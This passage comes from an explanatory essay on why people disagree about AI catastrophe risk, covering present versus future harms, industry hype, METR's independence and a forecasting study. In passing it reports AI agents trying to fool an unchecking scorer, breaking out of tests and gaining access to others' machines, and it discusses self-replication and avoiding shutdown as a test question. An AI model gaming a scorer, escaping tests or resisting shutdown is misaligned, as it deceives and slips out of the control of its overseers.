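Rethink Priorities found that people who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement most often did so because they thought other things mattered more. One argument for putting present harms first is that nobody has to forecast them. When police arrest someone because of a faulty facial-recognition match, that person is harmed now, and lawmakers know roughly what would help. People working on present harms can also tell quickly whether a remedy works, while those trying to prevent extinction may never find out.

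Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reach a related conclusion, though they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think that how soon AI affects society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They also describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their priority is to reform institutions, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

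This is a real and well-informed disagreement with people such as Cotra. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about organisations, there will be time to notice problems in deployed systems and respond. Their argument is weakest for the AI companies themselves, which can adopt a new model internally on the day it finishes training. Hospitals and banks may take ten years to reorganise around AI, but that would not slow down a system that causes trouble before its release, as the agents at OpenAI did.

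A person can rank a risk below others without denying it. Two people might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. One believes that a hundred more researchers could bring it down to 4.9%, and that nothing else they could fund would do as much good. The other believes those researchers would achieve nothing until the dangerous systems exist, and would rather fund work against online fraud. They disagree only about what money can do. Conversely, someone who thinks the chance is only 0.1% may rank it first because so much is at stake.

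To find out whether a newcomer doubts the danger or only ranks it below other problems, one could ask whether they would want work on misalignment done if it took no resources from other work. Someone who says yes has a view about priorities, while someone who says it would still be pointless probably doubts the danger.

The two lists of priorities also overlap. Rules that make companies report incidents would help with both chatbots that harm teenagers and agents that break out of tests. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that hearing about catastrophe makes people care less about immediate harms. The priorities still compete to some extent for grants and skilled people, which are more limited.

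### "They would not build it if they believed it"

dvd's students dismissed executives' warnings on the ground that sincere people would not build such a machine. That would be a strong argument against an executive who claimed to be certain of disaster. Most claim something much weaker, that there is a modest chance of it, and competition can give a sincere person with that belief a reason to carry on.

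Suppose the head of a company thinks its project has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, but that if it stopped, a more careless rival would take its place and the chance would be 12%. Continuing then looks safer, though 10% is still a terrible risk. The heads of three companies could all sincerely reason this way, each believing the others to be the careless ones, and together create a race more dangerous than any of their projects alone. But this belief is suspiciously convenient for someone who also stands to become very rich, and outsiders are right to ask for evidence that the company really is more careful.

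OpenAI also says it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 partly because such a system could work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. It adds that this doesn't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement. Sceptics can fairly object that the plan for dealing with risky AI involves building more capable AI, but this doesn't show that OpenAI disbelieves in the risk.

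### "It is hype"

Others suspect that the warnings are advertising. An AI that might end the world sounds powerful, and Anthropic's warnings about the pace of its research appeared in a filing to sell shares. When the company also keeps the best evidence secret, as it did with METR's assessment, outsiders, including investors and critics, cannot verify a claim that makes it look good.

Hype doesn't explain everything the companies have published. Investors would probably not be impressed to learn that OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that wasn't checking, or that OpenAI had to cancel a product. The figures Naam uses to argue that AI is much less capable than people think came from OpenAI and Google.

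More importantly, many of the people who give the warning do not sell AI. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Philosophers developed the argument before there was much of an AI industry to promote, so it would exist in much the same form even if every company executive had kept quiet.

Evaluators can be more or less independent, however, and Gyges (2026) flatly denies that METR is a meaningful check on Anthropic in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these could not legally audit a client, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post about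 GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. These are good reasons to want evaluators with legal powers. They are weaker reasons to distrust METR's bad news, because a group that depends on a company's goodwill has more reason to understate problems than to exaggerate them.

A speaker's motive should matter more when people can't check the claim for themselves. If a smoke-alarm salesman explains that fires spread faster through open doors, his commission doesn't affect whether that is true, and anyone can check the reasoning. But if he says he inspected the wiring upstairs and found it dangerous, the customer has only his word. The misalignment argument contains both kinds of claim. A newcomer can work through instrumental convergence independently, but has to take somebody's word that Anthropic's progress has doubled.

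A motive to exaggerate makes testimony about a danger less informative, but does not turn it into evidence of safety. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and an executive would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings attract attention. The executive's warning should raise the newcomer's estimate only to about 14%. A scientist with nothing to gain might warn 50% of the time if the danger were real and 10% if it were not, so the scientist's warning should raise the estimate to about 36%. If the executive were equally likely to warn in either case, the estimate should stay at 10%, and it should fall only if the executive were more likely to warn when the danger was not real.

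### What a long debate changed

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to try to work out why. The concerned group were experts on AI and related subjects, while the sceptical group were mostly superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

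Neither group changed its estimate much. The concerned group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. By then all the participants had spent a long time on the arguments, so ignorance of the subject is a poor explanation for the remaining gap. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the participants may have been unusually firm in their views.

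Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and they expected fairly similar things to happen in the next few years. Rosenberg and colleagues trace their disagreement to longer-term expectations and more general differences in outlook. The sceptics tended to think that change would be slow, that people would adapt, and that killing everyone is so difficult that anyone predicting it needs very strong evidence. The concerned group thought that creating something more intelligent than people was dangerous in itself, and that it was the sceptics who needed strong evidence for their confidence.

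The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether an independent group such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if it did, and the concerned would be reassured if it did not, but the participants expected the answer to close only about 1 percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap. The agents of 2026 have gained access to other people's machines, which covers part of the question but falls well short of surviving on their own.

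The groups were much closer when asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a collapse in population or in people's well-being, within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance of catastrophe this century at about one in a thousand, but their median answer to this broader question was 30%, compared with 40% for the concerned group.
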